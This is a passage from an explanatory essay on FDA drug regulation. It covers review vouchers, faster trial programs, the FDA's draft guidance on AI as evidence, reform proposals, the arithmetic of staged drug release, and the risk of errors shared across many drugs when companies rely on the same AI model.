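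A better argument against the vouchers is that the reassuring record of quick reviews may not apply to the drugs that receive them. In the past, reviewers probably finished early because the data were clean. A voucher sets a short deadline before reviewers know whether the data are clean, and FDA may award it because the company agreed to lower its prices or build a US factory.

FDA did let its reviewers miss the target. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the agency had delayed two voucher reviews over safety and efficacy concerns. It postponed its decision on a new use for Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which was already on sale, by more than a month after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death that it considered related to treatment. For bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, reviewers wanted two more weeks to consider its potential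 for abuse and whether the trial data showed a benefit.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays "a very good sign." They are desirable if Carpenter and colleagues are right that deadlines cause mistakes. But bitopertin was also a candidate for accelerated approval, so its reviewers had only weeks to judge whether a change in a blood measurement would help patients. A short review is riskiest when the evidence is thin, because the decision then depends most on the reviewers' judgment.

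Political influence is a separate problem, and it can delay a drug's approval as well as rush it. In a memo, the acting head of FDA's drug center described how his predecessor repeatedly overruled career staff on Tzield, according to a news report cited by Public Citizen. The report's headline says the predecessor was blocking the approval.

### Starting and running trials faster

Operation TrialBlazer is the health department's effort to remove delays in early human testing. A US company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with FDA before it can give a new drug to its first volunteers. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, acting head of FDA's center for biologics, writes that phase 1 trials take up to two years in the US but take nine months in China. He blames slow ethics reviews, contracts and enrollment at hospitals, as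 well as unclear requirements that lead companies to submit more data than FDA needs.

Under a pilot that the FDA formally launched on September 15, 2026, research institutions will help companies prepare these applications (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). If this saves a year of preparation, regulators lose no human safety data. But if "clearer" requirements came to mean fewer laboratory tests of the kind that might have detected fialuridine's toxicity, the first volunteers would bear the risk.

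Another pilot, of "real-time clinical trials" (RTCT), lets FDA see trial data almost as soon as doctors record them. Normally, staff copy results from hospital records into a separate system, the company combines them, and FDA receives them much later. For *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Schell asked participants what they expect. Paul Burton, chief medical officer of the drug company Amgen, hopes to reduce the burden on patients and clinics by building trials into routine care. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania says it is too early to know whether the system will save work.

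Real-time data reduce the time needed to record and analyze cases. In the earlier example of a harm that appears after 24 months, this would save at most three of the 39 months. Real-time data help more when a harm begins within days, because FDA could stop a dangerous trial before more people enroll.

Schell also reports a worry that regulators will react to immature signals. Repeated checks do make false alarms more likely. If researchers check a harmless drug once for a particular harm, using the usual 5 percent threshold, they have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they check ten times at regular intervals as the data come in, the chance rises to about 19 percent. Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check, but then a real harm has to be more obvious to trigger an alarm.

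The most ambitious program is SURPASS, which the health department's research agency, ARPA-H, announced on September 30, 2026. Owens (2026) reports in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* that it will fund teams for five years to try new kinds of trial. It plans to use automation, real-time analysis, and "phaseless" trials, which run without the usual breaks between phases and need fewer patients. Daria Fedyukina, the program's manager, sees no reason it can't aim to cut costs tenfold and time by half or more.

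Companies can remove the gaps between trial phases without losing safety data, but they lose data if they test fewer patients. If a company tests a drug in 750 people instead of 1,500 and sees no cases of a harm, the highest plausible risk of that harm doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. If the cost per patient fell tenfold, a company could test 15,000 people for the price of 1,500 and lower that limit to 1 in 5,000. But companies have little reason to choose the larger trial unless regulators ask for it.

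### When can a model count as evidence?

In January 2025, FDA issued a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, on how companies can use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA says it had by then seen more than 500 applications with AI components since 2016. It asks companies to define the question, state what the model will do, assess the risk of relying on it, and then plan, carry out and document tests of whether it is reliable enough for that job. The tests should be stricter when more depends on the model.

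The draft does not cover AI used to discover drugs or to handle routine paperwork. So a company can use any model to invent a molecule, but it has to justify a model that replaces an animal study or sorts reports of side effects. This boundary is sensible because the molecule still has to go through every later test, whereas replacing a test with a model may remove the chance to catch the model's errors.

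The guidance is a draft that FDA marks "not for implementation," so it is not settled policy. Readers may also have trouble finding it, because FDA's pages currently use both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" for the same technology. FDA (2026) explains that federal agencies now say "Super Intelligence" under an executive order.

FDA also uses AI. Its staff have a language model called Elsa, which can write and summarize reports, and the agency has announced plans for AI agents to support reviews. But the commissioner who championed these tools and the agency's chief AI officer have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but outsiders quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) say it is unclear who is in charge of the agency's AI work.

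### Four proposals for reform

In their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi add safeguards to their rule that the FDA should tie each required study to an uncertainty. They say companies should test their models against outcomes in real patients, not just against other models, and show reviewers the training data and the ways each model can fail. Monitoring would continue after approval.

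The rule works well when analysis can supply the answer, as with biosimilars. It is harder to apply to harms that nobody has thought of. Before the first cases, no regulator would have listed "clots with low platelets" as an uncertainty about Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, so no study would have been matched to it. A requirement to treat 1,500 people gives unexpected harms a chance to appear, even though it answers no particular question. The proposal can still work if FDA treats unforeseen harms as an uncertainty in their own right, which can be reduced only by treating enough people and following them for long enough.

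Song and colleagues, who found that new cancer drugs look slightly worse with longer follow-up, suggest that regulators review a drug's safety again after a certain amount of cumulative use instead of on a fixed date. This makes sense for rare harms, since a drug that reaches 100,000 people in a year needs a review sooner than one that reaches 1,000.

For late harms, the number of people who have reached each year of treatment would be a better trigger for a safety review than total person-years. If 100,000 people each take a drug for one year, they supply 100,000 person-years but no information about the third year. For natalizumab, FDA could have scheduled a review for when 2,000 patients were entering their third year, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a case of PML.

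Kaltenboeck and colleagues, at the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review and a consulting firm, propose changes to accelerated approval based partly on interviews with drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts. They want the FDA to say publicly, before the results of a confirmatory trial are known, how much a change in the surrogate should help patients and how soon. If the trial fails, the FDA would publish an "after action report" on why the surrogate didn't predict the benefit. The agency would need new legal powers for some of this, because much of what companies tell it is confidential.

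These reports could also help researchers check early markers of harm, since much of the information they need now stays in company files. Publishing failures would help researchers answer some questions through analysis instead of waiting.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also want each drug to have a rating of how uncertain its evidence is, and they want doctors to get patients' consent before prescribing a drug with accelerated approval. Patients in trials already give informed consent, but people who get the same drug from their own doctor often don't know that its benefit is unconfirmed. Consent would matter most for gene therapies, because a patient can't stop the treatment if later evidence is unfavorable. Asking for consent wouldn't reveal any harm sooner, though, and doctors aren't currently paid for the extra time it would take.

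Teslo would make early trials easier to start. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the researchers notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Industry leaders told her informally that clinics there can begin dosing about twice as fast as in the US. She would keep the FDA involved in high-risk cases such as new gene therapies.

More early trials would give AI developers the human data they lack, and would directly sacrifice little safety knowledge because these trials were never large enough to find rare harms. A second official review wouldn't guarantee safety either, since another committee reading fialuridine's animal data would probably have missed the danger too. But more volunteers could still be injured simply because more untested drugs reached people.

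Teslo's other proposal, better surrogate endpoints, needs more care. She describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a substitute for counting fractures in osteoporosis trials. Using it could spare companies from enrolling more than 10,000 women, but those women also supply most of the safety data. Regulators could accept bone density as proof of benefit and still require a few thousand women to take the drug for three years, with some of that follow-up after approval. Companies would save money, and the amount of safety evidence would no longer depend on how many patients it takes to prove the drug works.

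### Releasing a drug in stages

Regulators could also approve a drug early but limit how many people receive it at first. To see what this would achieve, suppose a drug starts a process in the body that injures 1 person in 5,000 exactly two years after the first dose, and stopping the drug doesn't prevent the injury.

If 100,000 new patients start the drug each year, 200,000 people will have taken it before the first case can appear, and about 40 of them will be injured. If regulators allow only 20,000 new patients a year, 40,000 people will have taken it by then, and about eight will be injured.

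More people will start the drug while regulators wait for enough cases to act. Let p be the risk, R the number of new patients a year, L the latency in years, and k the number of cases needed before regulators stop sales. Then:

$$\text{people injured} \approx pRL + k$$

If regulators act after three cases, about 43 people are injured with the fast release and 11 with the slow one. But regulators learn of the problem later with the slow release. Cases appear at a rate of 20 a year with the fast release, so the third arrives about eight weeks after the two-year mark. With the slow release they appear at four a year, so the third arrives about nine months after that mark.

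Over the first two years, the slow release leads to 32 fewer injuries, but 160,000 fewer people get the drug. The next table shows what those people would lose by waiting in four invented cases.

| Disease and alternatives | What the new drug adds | Lost when 160,000 people go without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal disease, no other treatment | Saves 1 life per 100 people treated | 1,600 lives |
| Fatal disease, existing drug nearly as good | Saves 1 more life per 10,000 | 16 lives |
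| Skin disease, no other treatment | Clears the skin of 58 more people per 100 | Clear skin for 92,800 people |
| Skin disease, existing drug nearly as good | Clears the skin of 5 more people per 100 | Clear skin for 8,000 people |

If the injury is always fatal, limiting the drug in the first row would be a serious mistake, because 1,600 people would die to save 32. In the second row, the limit would prevent 16 more deaths than it causes. We can't settle the third row by arithmetic, because people will disagree about how much clear skin is worth a small risk of death. In the last row, most patients could take the existing drug and lose little, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

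These comparisons assume that the drug has the hidden danger, but nobody knows that at approval. If only one drug in ten has it, a policy of slow release would delay all ten drugs but prevent injuries from only one, an average of 3.2 injuries prevented per drug. In the second row, the policy would then result in 16 deaths while saving about three lives.

We can write this as a rule. Let b be the chance that the drug saves a given patient who would otherwise wait, and q the chance that it has the hidden danger. When the benefit and the injury are equally serious, a slower release is worthwhile only if:

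$$b < q \times p$$

The number of patients and the length of the wait cancel out because they affect both sides equally. With q at 1 in 10 and p at 1 in 5,000, a limit would be justified only if the drug's added benefit were smaller than 1 life in 50,000. For a late injury that affects 1 person in 100, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000.

So the decision depends heavily on how large a hidden risk could be, which trials before approval help to estimate. By the rule of three, if no cases appear among 3,000 people in two years, the upper limit on the risk over that period is about 1 in 1,000. With only 100 people, it is about 30 in 1,000. For a drug designed quickly with AI's help and tested in a small, short trial, the limit would often be closer to the higher figure. A slow release best suits drugs that have little long-term data and add little to existing treatment.

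The value of a staged release also depends on whether stopping the drug stops the harm. Suppose the injury only happens to people who take the drug for the full two years. If everyone stops when regulators see the third case, almost all of the 215,000 people who have started the drug by then will be safe. Staged release prevents no injuries in this case, and it delays the discovery by about seven months. It therefore suits gene therapies and drugs that might start a cancer, while for a daily pill whose effects wear off, good monitoring and a quick way to reach patients may protect them better.

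Someone would also have to decide which patients get a new drug first. Patients with no alternative have the most to gain, and FDA used this principle when it restricted Skysona to boys without a matched donor. But a drug's harms can be harder to recognize in very sick patients. If there are more eligible patients than places, a lottery would be fair and would also create a comparison group. Researchers could follow the people still waiting and see how often they develop the same illnesses as treated patients.

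Some insurers already impose a crude form of staged release. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Independence Blue Cross announced it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. Such a rule makes a dying patient with no alternative wait as long as someone with several good options, while people who can pay for the drug themselves don't have to wait.

### When many drugs arrive at once

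If AI produces ten times as many good candidates, companies will compete for the same trial patients. In the earlier osteoporosis example, a trial of a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures needs about 5,570 women in each of two groups. Testing ten such drugs in separate trials would require about 111,400 women. Testing them in a single "platform" trial, with one shared control group, would require about 61,300, and just as many women would take each drug.

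The SURPASS program plans to include platform trials, which compare several drugs with one shared control group. This could reduce the number of patients needed without losing safety data. The drawback is that a fluke in the control group affects every comparison. If a trial tested ten drugs and its control group happened to have unusually few strokes, all ten drugs would appear to cause strokes.

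Sharing a control group helps much less with rare diseases. Barth syndrome, for example, has fewer than 150 known patients in the US. If five companies each had a drug for it and every patient joined a trial, each drug would be tested on at most 30 people. Even if none of those 30 suffered a particular harm, its true risk could still be 10 percent. More candidates would give these patients more chances of a good treatment but leave less evidence about each drug, so someone would have to choose which drugs to test first.

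FDA also has a limited number of reviewers. Public Citizen cites figures showing that the agency lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 in 2026, though these cover all FDA staff, not just drug reviewers. Sipes notes that company fees pay more than half the drug review budget, so more applications would bring in more money. New reviewers still need training, and until they are ready, a voucher mostly moves one drug ahead of others in the same queue. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard told Reuters that FDA also risked wasting resources by awarding vouchers to drugs still in early development, before anyone knew whether they worked.

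When many similar drugs are on sale, a hidden danger in one of them takes longer to detect but injures fewer people. Suppose ten companies equally divide the 100,000 new patients a year from the staged-release example, and only one company's drug is dangerous. That drug reaches 10,000 people a year, so regulators wait about 18 months after the two-year mark for a third case. By then it has injured about seven people, compared with 43 when everyone took the same drug. Competition limits how many people take each new drug, as a staged release does, but nobody has to go without treatment.

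If instead all ten drugs share the danger, regulators who examine each drug separately would wait for three cases for each one, and about 70 people would be injured. If they pooled the reports for the whole group, they would see the third case as early as they would with a single drug and could keep the total near 43. Pooling mattered for the PI3K inhibitors, where the concern about deaths became convincing only when doctors looked at several of the drugs together.

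More drugs also create more combinations. Fifty new drugs can form 1,225 pairs, and 500 can form 124,750. Few patients will take any given pair, so trials will test hardly any of these pairs. AI could search health records for combinations that appear harmful, but it would also find many that appear so only by chance. If analysts check each of 500 drugs for 1,000 kinds of illness, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, they will have about 500 false alarms to investigate.

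### When every company relies on the same model

A mistake by one company's toxicologists usually affects one drug, but a mistake in a model that the whole industry uses could affect many. Suppose regulators approve 100 drugs that a model has cleared, and on average one of them damages the liver. If the model's errors are unrelated, the chance of five or more harmful drugs is only about 1 in 300. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model's training missed one way drugs damage the liver, in which case 20 of the 100 drugs are harmful, and that otherwise none are. The average is still one harmful drug, but the chance of five or more is now 1 in 20.

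The problem gets worse if companies use the same model to design a drug and to assess its safety. In the earlier example of a test with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, five of the 860 cleared drugs were harmful. Repeating the same test would clear all five again. A second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors would catch four or five of them. Two models trained on the same list of dangerous drugs may make related errors, even if different companies built them, so a test on living cells or in patients is a better check than another prediction.

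The same applies to FDA's own tools. If a company uses a language model to write its safety summary and a reviewer uses a similar one to read it, the company and the reviewer may both miss the same thing. Elsa can still save time, but some reviewers should keep reading the underlying cases.

Under its draft guidance, FDA would judge each model in the context of one decision, which is right for a single application but doesn't address errors shared across many. The agency could keep a register of which models, and which versions, supported each approval. If a drug caused a harm that the model had predicted it wouldn't, FDA could quickly find every other drug that relied on the same prediction and check the patients taking those drugs first. A shared error would still injure some people before FDA detected it.
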